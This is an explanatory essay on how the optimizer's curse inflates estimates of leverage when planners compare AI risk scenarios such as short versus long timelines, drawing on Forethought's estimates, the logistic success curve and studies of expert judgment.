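# The optimizer's curse in estimates of leverage across AI risk scenarios

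## Scenarios, probability and leverage

The optimizer's curse is that an option chosen for its high estimated value tends to be worth less than the estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased on its own. People who work on the risks of advanced AI often estimate how likely each possible future is and how much their work would change the outcome there, which is called leverage. They then prepare for the futures where the product of the two looks largest. The leverage figures are rough guesses. Existing work applies the optimizer's curse to charities and to rankings of existential threats, and extending it to leverage is an inference from the same mathematics.

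A scenario, or world, is one way the future of AI could go, such as transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) arriving before 2029. Planners divide the future into scenarios because the same work can be very valuable in one and almost worthless in another. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several examples. Outreach to high-school and college students does much less good if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Supporting candidates for state office does more good when they have time to reach more influential offices. Detailed plans built on existing techniques are most valuable when time is short. Plenty of work helps either way, since research aimed at an early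 arrival also builds a community that can turn to other problems if transformative AI arrives late. But nobody can do everything, so choosing between two projects often means choosing which world to prepare for.

That choice depends on each scenario's probability and leverage. Probability is how likely the scenario is to occur, and leverage is the expected difference a unit of effort makes if it does. Forethought defines leverage in much the same way, as expected impact conditional on a scenario, and treats probability as a separate question that planners must also answer. Multiplying probability by leverage gives the expected value of a unit of effort before anyone knows which scenario will occur.

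In a constructed example, a researcher gives a 20% probability to transformative AI before 2029 and 80% to a later arrival. She guesses that a year of work aimed at the early world would cut the chance of catastrophe there by 3 in a million, and that a year aimed at the later world would cut it by 1 in a million. With the later world as the reference, the early world has a leverage multiplier of 3, which is its leverage divided by the reference scenario's. Multiplying probability by leverage gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the early world and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the later one. Dividing each by their sum, 1.4, gives leverage-weighted shares of 43% and 57%, so the later world is more important. At a multiplier of 4 the two would tie, and at 5 the early world would lead with 56%. If the real multiplier is 3 and the researcher guesses 5, she wrongly ranks the early world first.

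### The logistic success curve

Much of the reasoning about leverage rests on a simple model of how effort turns into success. Let x stand for the amount of progress people make on the problem of making AI safe, minus the difficulty of the problem. The model takes the chance of success, p, to be a logistic function of x:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat where success is close to impossible or close to certain. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is the rate at which p rises with progress. The slope is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.0099 at both 1% and 99%. A little progress therefore raises p about 25 times as much in a world where the chance of success is 50% as in one where it is 1% or 99%.

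The reason is easier to see in odds. On a logistic curve, each step of progress multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, wherever one starts. Suppose a project raises the odds by 10%. Even odds become 1.1 to 1, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 52.4%. Odds of 1 to 99 become 1.1 to 99, which raises the chance from 1% to 1.1%. The same proportional improvement in odds therefore adds 2.4 percentage points in the first world and about 0.1 in the second.

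In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that a project that helps in worlds with a 50% chance of doom is probably a better choice than one that helps in worlds with a 1% or 99% chance. Researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely should therefore aim at worlds that are worse than they expect, because those are closer to a 50% chance, and Shlegeris reports that many prominent researchers do so for roughly this reason. Those who think catastrophe is likely should aim at worlds that are better than they expect.

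Shlegeris traces the point to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who made it in 2017 in a dialogue about computer security, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. An investor, Amber, begs a security expert, Coral, to advise a drone company whose head takes no interest in security. Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be well worth the trouble. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. The odds against the company are perhaps 1,000,000 to 1, and good advice, tactfully given, might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance. The same fivefold improvement would take a project with a 15% chance of success to about 47%, a gain some 80,000 times larger.

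*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* credits Mary Phuong with separating two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to work on the worlds where they do. The argument from the logistic curve is relevant only to the second question, though it is easy to misread as a reason to believe that the bad worlds are the likely ones. A researcher can think a bad scenario improbable and still have good reason to work on it.

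The curve yields large multipliers only near its ends. Between a 20% and an 80% chance of success, the slope never falls below 0.16, so differences in slope alone can give one world at most about 1.6 times the leverage of another. Near the ends, the slope is almost proportional to the chance of success or the chance of failure, whichever is smaller, so a small absolute error about a nearly hopeless world produces a large relative error in its leverage. If someone puts the chance of success in such a world at 3% and it is really 1%, they overestimate its leverage by a factor of almost three. In the middle of the curve, an error of ten percentage points hardly changes the estimate.

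Here p is the chance of success within one world, which an overall figure can hide. Suppose someone puts the overall chance of success at 50% because the problem is equally likely to be nearly hopeless (1%) or nearly solved (99%). The slope is then 0.0099 in both possible worlds, not the 0.25 that corresponds to an overall 50%. Splitting the future into scenarios shows the difference.

Leverage also depends on more than the slope. The progress that a unit of effort buys can differ between worlds, for instance because governments and other funders have already taken up the problem in one of them. The value of success can differ too. Forethought complains that arguments about timelines tend to consider only how much risk people can remove, when the benefit of preventing an AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from humans) also depends on how good the future would be without one. A fuller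 model multiplies progress per unit of effort, the slope p(1 − p), and the value at stake. The published leverage figures that try to account for such factors all involve guesswork.

### Conditioning and weighting

A planner can use leverage in two ways. Conditioning on impact means picking out the worlds where effort matters most and planning as though one of them were real. Weighting by impact means keeping probability and leverage as separate numbers and multiplying them for every world. The two methods often agree but can differ. The invented figures below assume that the stakes and the progress per unit of effort are the same in every world, so leverage is just the slope.

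| World | Probability | Chance of success | Leverage, p(1 − p) | Probability × leverage | Leverage-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 70% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.063 | 55% |
| Contested | 20% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.050 | 43% |
| Dire | 10% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.002 | 2% |

Someone who conditions on impact chooses the contested world, which has the highest leverage. Someone who weights leverage by probability puts the favourable world first, because it is 3.5 times as probable and the contested world has only 2.8 times its leverage. Shlegeris's comparison between a 50% world and a 1% or 99% world also needs to be qualified by probability, since it is based only on slopes. The advice to favour the 50% world holds unless the alternative is more than about 25 times as probable. Against a world with a 90% chance of success, that threshold falls to 2.8 times, which ordinary differences in probability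 can exceed.

Conditioning also inflates the apparent return on the work. A unit of effort is worth 0.25 in the contested world, but its expected value today is only 0.05 because that world has a one-in-five chance of being the actual one. A planner who forgets this discount will overvalue the project fivefold when comparing it with other uses of the time or money.

The problem gets worse when people condition on more than one improbable assumption. Late in MIRI's dialogue, Amber proposes assuming that everything Coral has said is false, because otherwise there is no way to win. Coral might forgive one such assumption in a lifetime, but she calls making a habit of it madness, because the assumptions accumulate until the world the planner imagines has almost no chance of being the real one. Four independent assumptions, each with a 25% chance of being true, have about a 0.4% chance of all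 being true. A plan that relies on all four gets its leverage from their being true, and at least one is probably false.

A planner can also put a world in the wrong category. If the chance of success in the dire world above were really 20%, its leverage would be 0.16 and its product 0.016, about eight times the figure in the table. The planner might notice this mistake while all the worlds are still under consideration, but would have little reason to revisit the dire world after excluding it.

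Conditioning does make concrete planning easier, because the planner has to consider only one world. It also loses little when that world's probability times leverage is much larger than any other's. But conditioning is then a shortcut to the answer weighting would give, and the planner has to do the multiplication at least once to know whether the shortcut is safe. A weakness of weighting is that it takes the leverage estimates as given, so if the 0.25 is wrong, the product is wrong in the same proportion.

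### Estimates, true values and errors

An estimate is someone's approximation of a true value. This distinction is clear for a parcel's weight, which a better scale can measure more accurately, but less clear for leverage. The future happens only once, so nobody can compare the same decade with and without one researcher's work. Even perfect hindsight would give an awkward answer, because the work either tipped the final outcome or, far more probably, did not. "True leverage" would then be zero in nearly every case and enormous in a few.

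A more useful standard is the leverage that a fully informed evaluator would assign. This evaluator knows everything that anyone could find out today about how hard the problem is, who is working on it and what the work achieves, and reasons without mistakes, but does not know how later chance events will turn out. Estimation error is the gap between the estimate and this evaluator's figure. The standard is an idealisation, and two such evaluators who started from different assumptions might not agree exactly, but it gives the word "error" a meaning.

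An estimation method is unbiased if its errors average to zero over many uses, though any single estimate may still be badly off. The future happens only once, so the "many uses" here are estimates that different people make for different scenarios.

The standard deviation measures how large the errors typically are. To get it, one squares each error's distance from the average error, averages the squares and takes the square root. Errors of −2, −1, +1 and +2 average to zero, so the method that produced them looks unbiased. Their squares average 2.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.6. When errors follow a bell curve, roughly two thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

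Leverage figures come from multiplying uncertain quantities, so their errors multiply too and are best measured on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The error spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the estimation error on this scale. If σ is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, about two thirds of estimates fall between a third of the true value and three times it, and about 95% fall within a factor of nine of it. Real leverage also differs from one scenario to the next, and the true spread, τ, is the standard deviation of those differences on the same scale.

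The logarithmic scale does not include zero or negative numbers, so it cannot represent work that does nothing or does harm. Also, estimates that are unbiased in logarithms are too high on average in plain units. If the true multiplier is 1 and the guesses are 3 and 1/3 equally often, the logarithms average out correctly, but the guesses themselves average 1.67.

A prior is what someone believes about a scenario's leverage before estimating it. Someone who knows only that a colleague is thinking about AI arriving in the 2030s might guess that a year of work in that scenario matters between a third and three times as much as in others. If the colleague then calculates a figure of fifty times, either the scenario has extraordinary leverage or the calculation is wrong. The stronger the prior, the more likely an error is.

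## How leverage is estimated and how far the guesses can be off

Planners estimate a scenario's leverage by breaking it into parts they feel able to guess, such as how much risk their work could remove and how good the future would be if it succeeded, and multiplying the guesses. Forethought's note on timelines, by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, is a useful example because it shows each author's numbers side by side.

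### Forethought's estimate

The note compares three scenarios, in which AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies is very likely the first to do this, capabilities then rise quickly, and governments have prepared little. By 2035, AI at today's level has had a decade to spread through the economy, and China may be ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and people working on AI safety have had two more decades to learn and gather resources.

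Work can help in any of these scenarios by making an AI takeover less likely, which the authors call takeover impact. It can also improve the future that follows if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI, which they call trajectory impact. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of a future without one, on a scale where 0 is as bad as takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. With P₀ and K₀ for the values without extra effort and P₁ and K₁ for the values with it, the total gain is

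P₁K₁ − P₀K₀ = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term on the right is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact.

Taylor and MacAskill give numbers only for K₀. They assume that nearly all the value lies in the chance of a near-best future, and they estimate that chance by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps going well.

| Probability of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
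|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of compromise between values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

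Taylor calls most of these inputs "illegible guesses", but shows some of the reasoning behind the top row. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every rival and the United States an 85% chance. If China leads, Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at 50%. If the United States leads, the chance of a coup is 22%. The combined risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 ≈ 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2045, Taylor raises China's chance of a lead to 50% and lowers the American one to 35%. If both chances of a lead had stayed at their 2027 levels, the same arithmetic would have given 89% for 2045 instead of roughly 75%, so the estimate depends heavily on a single geopolitical premise.

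The note also gives the product of Taylor's four factors for 2045 as 0.14, but they multiply to 0.157. With the corrected figure, the future is worth 1.75 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2045 one, rather than the 1.93 times Forethought reports.

Taylor expects a much better future than MacAskill does. Taylor's figure is 4.8 times MacAskill's for 2027, 4.0 times for 2035 and 3.3 times for 2045. Most of the gap comes from the third row, the chance that the people in power start out with values that would lead somewhere excellent after enough reflection. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies would have such values.

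Their ratios are much closer. Taylor finds the future 1.29 times as valuable in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and MacAskill finds it 1.54 times as valuable. If someone overestimates a factor by the same proportion in every scenario, the error cancels in the ratio, so a leverage multiplier can be more reliable than the leverage figures behind it. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Taylor and MacAskill worked together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments in the table.

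Even the order of the scenarios depends on small differences in the estimates. If Taylor had put the 2027 probabilities at 83%, 62% and 55% instead of 76%, 57% and 50%, the 2027 scenario would have tied with 2035. For the same result, MacAskill would have needed to raise 16% to 20% and 34.5% to 43%. Taylor and MacAskill write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have led them to rank the short timeline highest. They initially expected later scenarios to be better, and changed their minds partly because they had underrated how much influence China might gain. They think the numbers matter less than the concept that planners should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

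These numbers are not full estimates of leverage, because the note doesn't quantify how much takeover risk anyone could remove. Instead, it uses the ratios to set a threshold. On Taylor's figures, someone working to prevent takeover has more leverage in 2027 than in 2035 if the percentage-point cut they could make to the risk in 2027 is more than 1.29 times the cut they could make in 2035. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start now would meet that condition. It is less convinced that funders would, since large sums take time to spend well, and points them towards 2035. For trajectory impact, it tentatively favours scenarios around 2045, because avoiding takeover looks more likely with more time to prepare. Forethought could not decide whether the amount people could improve a future without takeover grows or shrinks with time.

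### Arguments for early and late scenarios

Most arguments about timelines concern the missing quantity, which is how much difference the work itself would make. People who favour early scenarios point out that few others will have had a chance to work on the problem by then, so each person adds more. Early AI will also probably resemble today's systems and come from today's companies, which makes useful preparation easier to identify. Plans for 2045 may be based on wrong assumptions about the technology, the companies and the leading country.

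Other arguments favour late scenarios. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in fifteen years. International agreements and political movements have to be built step by step, and adding people at the last moment cannot make up for lost time. Someone who expects the Trump administration to ignore advice on AI safety may also see more promise in scenarios where a later government makes the decisions.

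Some arguments in this debate are not really about leverage. One is that a planner can move from short-term to long-term work more easily than the reverse, which is a reason to do the short-term work first even if both scenarios have the same leverage. Another is that anyone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall should expect most of the remaining danger to lie in unusually early scenarios. But an early scenario's share of the total danger already includes its probability, so a planner who treats that share as leverage and then multiplies it by the scenario's probability counts the probability twice.

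Growth in the field makes each later researcher less important but gives today's recruiting and investment longer to compound. It is hard to guess how much longer-run growth matters. Forethought puts past growth in the effective altruism community, a movement that supplies many of the people and much of the money in AI safety, at 10–25% a year, and thinks a similar pace could continue. That range implies growth of between 2.1 and 6 times over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, and between 5.6 and 56 times over the eighteen years to 2045, when the high estimate of resources would be ten times the low one.

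The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* recommends planning for a wide range of AI arrival dates. Ord defends slow projects such as founding organisations and writing books, which can have high leverage if AI arrives late. A book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late still keeps 80% of its expected value. In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the balance favours early scenarios for most people.

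In the comment, Greenblatt accepts the wide range of dates but argues that short timelines have more leverage, partly because they are more neglected. Greenblatt also argues that it is easier to aim work at a world that has changed less, and that people tend to think better about concrete, nearby problems. Greenblatt considers early scenarios more dangerous and thinks this raises the value of most interventions. Work aimed at early scenarios is also expected to remain useful in later ones more often than the reverse.

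This conclusion depends heavily on probability. Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance that AI systems will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. At those odds, a scenario within five years is as probable as all the later ones together, so it ranks first if its leverage is even slightly higher. The researcher in the earlier example, who gave the early scenario 20%, needed a multiplier above 4. Greenblatt gives no multiplier, so readers with different probabilities cannot tell whether the argument still works for them.

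Greenblatt and Forethought disagree less than they appear to. Both favour early scenarios for experienced people who work directly on preventing takeover, and Greenblatt's "short" timelines extend several years beyond the end of 2027. They differ mainly over work to improve a future without takeover. The counterargument Greenblatt finds most appealing is that a large share of effort should perhaps go to such work, and that its leverage may be higher on long timelines. Greenblatt currently doubts both claims but is very uncertain.

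### How errors multiply

Suppose a leverage estimate is the product of four guesses, each typically off by a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, each guess then has an error spread of ln 2, or about 0.69. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and when errors are independent, the squares of their spreads add:

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²) = √(4 × 0.69²) ≈ 1.39 = ln 4

The product is therefore typically off by a factor of four. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of such estimates fall within a factor of sixteen of the true value.

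The total error is this low because independent overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If the same optimism about a scenario raises all four guesses, nothing cancels and the typical error is a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Not every input can be off by a factor of two, however. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so a guess of 97% can be only slightly too low. The factor of two better suits quantities such as the progress made in a year of work.

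The least certain input usually determines the total error. If three guesses are typically off by 20% and a fourth by a factor of four, their product is typically off by a factor of about 4.1. Making the three good guesses perfect would only reduce that to 4. Even if Taylor and MacAskill had agreed exactly on the risk of war and pandemics, the gap between their results would not have narrowed noticeably.

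A leverage multiplier compares two such products. If each is typically off by a factor of four and their errors are independent, the multiplier is typically off by a factor of about seven. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because the same doubtful assumptions enter both products, that factor falls to about 1.9. More of the error cancels when the scenarios are more alike. An error about the value of one more interpretability researcher may affect the estimates for 2027 and 2030 almost equally, so most of it would cancel. But a wrong guess about China's role in 2045 doesn't affect the estimate for a scenario that ends in 2027, so none of that error cancels when the two are compared.

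Errors about the chance of success can also bias leverage estimates upward. The logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so someone who wrongly puts a world's chance of success at 50% overestimates the slope, whether the real chance is higher or lower. If the real chance is 95%, the slope is 0.0475 instead of 0.25, and the world has about a fifth of the assumed leverage.

Uncertainty about p lowers the expected slope by an exact amount. If someone's beliefs about p have mean m and standard deviation s, the expected slope is

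m(1 − m) − s²

With a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the expected slope is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Using only the best guess of 50% gives 0.25, which is 56% too high. The formula holds everywhere on the curve, so using a single best guess for p always overstates the expected slope to some degree. But the error can go the other way for an individual world near either end of the curve. If someone rates a world at 5% and it is really at 50%, its slope is about five times what they assumed.

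### How reliably experts judge safety work

The factor of two was only an illustration. No published study appears to measure the errors in estimates of scenario leverage. The closest evidence is about how well experts judge the value of research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict which safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, each labeled with the one a researcher preferred. Scores from researchers who weren't in that researcher's discussion agree with the label an estimated 77% of the time.

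The 77% agreement rate describes unusually clear cases. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Discussion did not raise the overall rate. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and 77% when Baig and colleagues also required the researcher's two scores to differ by at least two points. The 77% therefore overstates the reliability of an ordinary judgment about safety research. However, the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and might have agreed more with longer to think.

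In the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. A planner estimating leverage in 2035 has to make the same kinds of judgment with less information.

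Judgments can also agree and still be inaccurate. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that TASTE compares judgments with expert preferences, not with how the research turned out. Their own test does use results, which is possible because its machine-learning tasks return a score within 40 hours of computing time, but nobody can run an AI risk scenario and score the outcome.

Experts have not always done well when their predictions could be checked against results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed language-processing researchers pairs of published ideas and asked which had performed better in experiments. The majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, although individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since each expert's own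 vote counts towards the majority and five people tossing coins would agree with theirs about 69% of the time. With only 45 pairs, the majority vote's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that experts are right when they agree.

Experts may agree more when the question is narrower. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, asked people to rate how strong a critique was, regardless of whether its conclusion was true. Final ratings were close, even on a critique where the raters held opposite views of the conclusion. Two planners could agree that neglectedness is a strong argument for early scenarios and still differ widely on how much leverage it implies.

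All of this is indirect evidence about scenario leverage. A leverage multiplier estimates how many times more valuable one option is than another, but a choice between two proposals shows only which one a researcher prefers. A researcher could choose the better option every time and still overestimate its advantage tenfold. TASTE's researchers also came from only two organisations, so shared mistakes may make their agreement look like accuracy. However, the evidence could also understate how well researchers can compare scenarios, because the proposals had passed several rounds of quality filtering and may have been harder to tell apart than two very different futures.

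A survey by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, comes closer to the way people calculate leverage, because it multiplies two judgments. Its 53 specialists rated areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress an extra $10 million would bring over two years. The survey ranked areas by the product of the two average scores. Research on how abilities emerge as AI systems grow came first, with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, but only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the three had rated its importance 4 instead of 5, it would have ranked third.

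## Why the highest of several estimates tends to be too high

One person's rating could decide which research area came first in that survey of specialists. If that rating was too generous, the area came first because of an error. Overestimates collect at the top of a ranking because overestimating an option raises its rank. Anyone who picks the top option is therefore unintentionally selecting partly for overestimation.

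In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University showed that the highest of several estimates tends to be too high even when every estimate is unbiased, and named this the optimizer's curse. They were writing about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

### The theorem

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Suppose a planner is choosing among several options. Each has a true value μ, which the planner cannot see, and an estimate V. The estimates are unbiased, so each option's V averages out to its μ. The planner chooses the option with the highest estimate. Call that option c, for chosen, and call the option with the highest true value b, for best. The planner's disappointment is the estimate of the chosen option minus its true value, and

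V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first inequality holds because no option has a true value above μ_b, and the second because no option has an estimate above V_c. The expression on the right averages zero because the estimate of option b is unbiased. The disappointment on the left is never smaller than that expression, so its average is at least zero.

If the estimates are unbiased, the error in the estimate for the best option, b, averages to zero, because b is the same option however the estimates turn out. The chosen option, c, depends on the errors. An option is more likely to be chosen when its error is high, so the estimate for c tends to be too high.

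In a constructed example, a late scenario has a true leverage of 4 and an early one has a true leverage of 3. A planner estimates the late one at 4.5 and the early one at 6, and so chooses the early one. The disappointment, which is the chosen scenario's estimate minus its true leverage, is 6 − 3 = 3. The highest estimate exceeds the highest true leverage by 6 − 4 = 2, and the late scenario's estimate exceeds its true leverage by 4.5 − 4 = 0.5.

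The proof requires the estimates to be unbiased on the scale the planner uses, which for leverage is the logarithmic scale. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or be independent, and the estimates don't have to be equally accurate. The average disappointment is zero if the best option always gets the highest estimate, and positive otherwise.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, split the disappointment into two parts. The first is the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option, which in the example is 6 − 4 = 2. The second is regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option, which is 4 − 3 = 1. A funder comparing AI safety with another cause needs to know the chosen scenario's true value, so the whole disappointment of 3 matters. A researcher who has already decided to work on AI safety loses only the regret.

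Disappointment can be large even when regret is zero. If all the options are equally good, choosing any of them causes no regret, but the winning estimate is still too high. Gelman (2026) likewise argues in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate and doesn't imply a bad decision.

### How large the overestimate is

The theorem shows that the highest estimate is too high on average, but not by how much. In the 2006 paper's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. It is above the true value seven times in eight, because it falls below zero only when all three estimates do.

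With two options, the higher estimate equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. Over many repetitions, the average of the two estimates is zero, so the expected overestimate is half the average distance. The difference between two independent errors with a spread of 1 has a spread of √2. The distance therefore averages 2/√π ≈ 1.13, which makes the expected overestimate 0.56.

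For n options, the chance that every error is below some value x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one is. With φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x, the average of the highest is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

which a computer can evaluate for any n. The table gives the results for options that are really equal. The last three columns convert them into ratios for leverage guesses that are typically off by a factor of two, three or four. Four is the typical error found earlier for a product of four guesses that are each off by a factor of two.

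| Equal options | Average overestimate, in error spreads | Guesses off by a factor of 2 | Off by a factor of 3 | Off by a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.2 times | 3.6 times | 5.0 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 times | 5.4 times | 8.4 times |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.7 times | 16 times | 32 times |

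Suppose five scenarios have the same true leverage and estimates of it are typically off by a factor of three. The spread of the errors in the logarithms is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so the logarithm of the highest estimate is too high by 1.16 × 1.10 ≈ 1.28 on average. Since e^1.28 ≈ 3.6, the scenario with the highest estimate typically appears to have 3.6 times its true leverage. This figure comes from averaging logarithms, and the plain average is higher because a few of the highest estimates have much larger errors.

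As the number of scenarios grows, the overestimate rises quickly at first and then slowly. Going from 2 scenarios to 10 raises it about as much as going from 10 to 100. The size of the individual errors matters more. With five scenarios, if the estimates are off by a factor of four instead of two, the overestimate rises from 2.2 times to 5.0 times, nearly as much as it would from adding 95 more scenarios.

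The lowest estimate tends to be too low. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, notes that by symmetry the expected distance from the lowest to the highest value is twice the expected highest value. The lowest of the five equal scenarios therefore typically looks 3.6 times less important than it is, and the highest appears to have about 13 times the leverage of the lowest. Errors alone would produce this 13-fold range, but a planner could easily take it as proof that the scenarios differ.

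The curse is largest when the options are equally good, because even perfect estimates could not separate them. The 2006 paper also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced, but a simulation error made those results wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them and found a larger curse that shrinks more slowly as the gaps between the options widen.

| Gap between neighbouring true values, in error spreads | Average disappointment, corrected | Figure in the 2006 paper | Chance of choosing the best option |
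|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The wrong figures match the gap between the winning estimate and the best option's true value, so they leave out the regret, which is the value lost by sometimes choosing a worse option. At a separation of one error spread, the disappointment is 0.54, of which 0.22 is that gap and 0.32 is the regret.

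When guesses are typically off by a factor of three, a gap of one error spread means that each scenario has three times the leverage of the next. Even with true leverages of 1, 3 and 9, the planner chooses the wrong scenario 27% of the time, and the chosen scenario typically looks 1.8 times as good as it is. If each scenario had nine times the leverage of the next, that factor would fall to about 1.3. The curse is therefore a minor problem for anyone who is confident that real leverage differs enormously between scenarios, although the main evidence for such differences is usually the estimates themselves.

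The highest estimate tends to be too high even when the true values are unequal and unevenly spaced. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated an evaluator ranking 30 charities. The charities' real effects had a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the estimation errors had a spread of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the charity it ranked first by about 50 lives per million dollars, or 25%. That charity was the best of the 30 in a narrow majority of runs, and titotal concludes that the evaluator should still choose it.

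That advice agrees with the simulations by Berman and colleagues, in which taking the highest uncorrected estimate worked best for minimising regret. The advice depends on the estimates being about equally uncertain, because an option with a much noisier estimate can rank highest through error alone.

### Auctions and regression to the mean

The optimizer's curse resembles an older idea about auctions called the winner's curse. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield argued that companies were earning poor returns on drilling rights because of the way bidding selects the winner. Suppose the rights to a tract are worth the same to every company, and each company's experts make an unbiased estimate of that value. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner is often the one whose experts overestimated the most. The textbook section *The Winner's Curse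 and Linkage* calculates that with ten bidders, the highest estimate is above the true value 99.9% of the time.

An auction involves the same arithmetic as the ten equal options, but the bidders all estimate one thing and each sees only their own estimate while bidding, whereas a planner estimates many things and sees all the estimates. The auction winner also has to pay the bid, so Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes a winner who loses money from one who makes a smaller profit than expected. The optimizer's curse corresponds to the milder version, since a high estimate doesn't require a planner to put more resources into a scenario. The planner may still lose the chance to spend the same time on something better.

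Some economists use the term "winner's curse" for the optimizer's curse that Smith and Winkler described, even when there is no auction. For example, *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) uses it for the case where a researcher picks the best policy in a randomised trial.

Auction experiments provide some evidence on whether people correct for the effect by instinct. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel 2003) reports that bidders who had taken part in at least one earlier experiment made an average profit of $4.32 per auction when three or four people were bidding, but lost an average of $0.54 when six or seven were. With more bidders, the winning estimate is more likely to be a large overestimate, so they should have bid more cautiously, but they bid more aggressively. Construction managers who took part in similar experiments did no better than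 students, though bidding for contracts was part of their job. Comparing scenarios is a different task, so these results are only weak evidence about it, but they give little reason to expect that a planner who looks at more scenarios will automatically trust the highest estimate less.

Regression to the mean is the broader tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones, whether or not anyone makes a choice based on them. The student with the top mark in one exam usually does a little worse in the next because the mark was partly luck, and the student with the lowest mark usually does a little better for the same reason.

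Regression to the mean can also give a reason to doubt a single estimate, such as the colleague's earlier figure of fifty times, even if nobody chose it from among others. Smith and Winkler's theorem gives no reason to doubt such an estimate, because with one option there is no selection and the average disappointment is zero. Unlike the theorem, however, regression to the mean requires an assumption about how much scenarios usually differ, because without one there is no mean to regress to.

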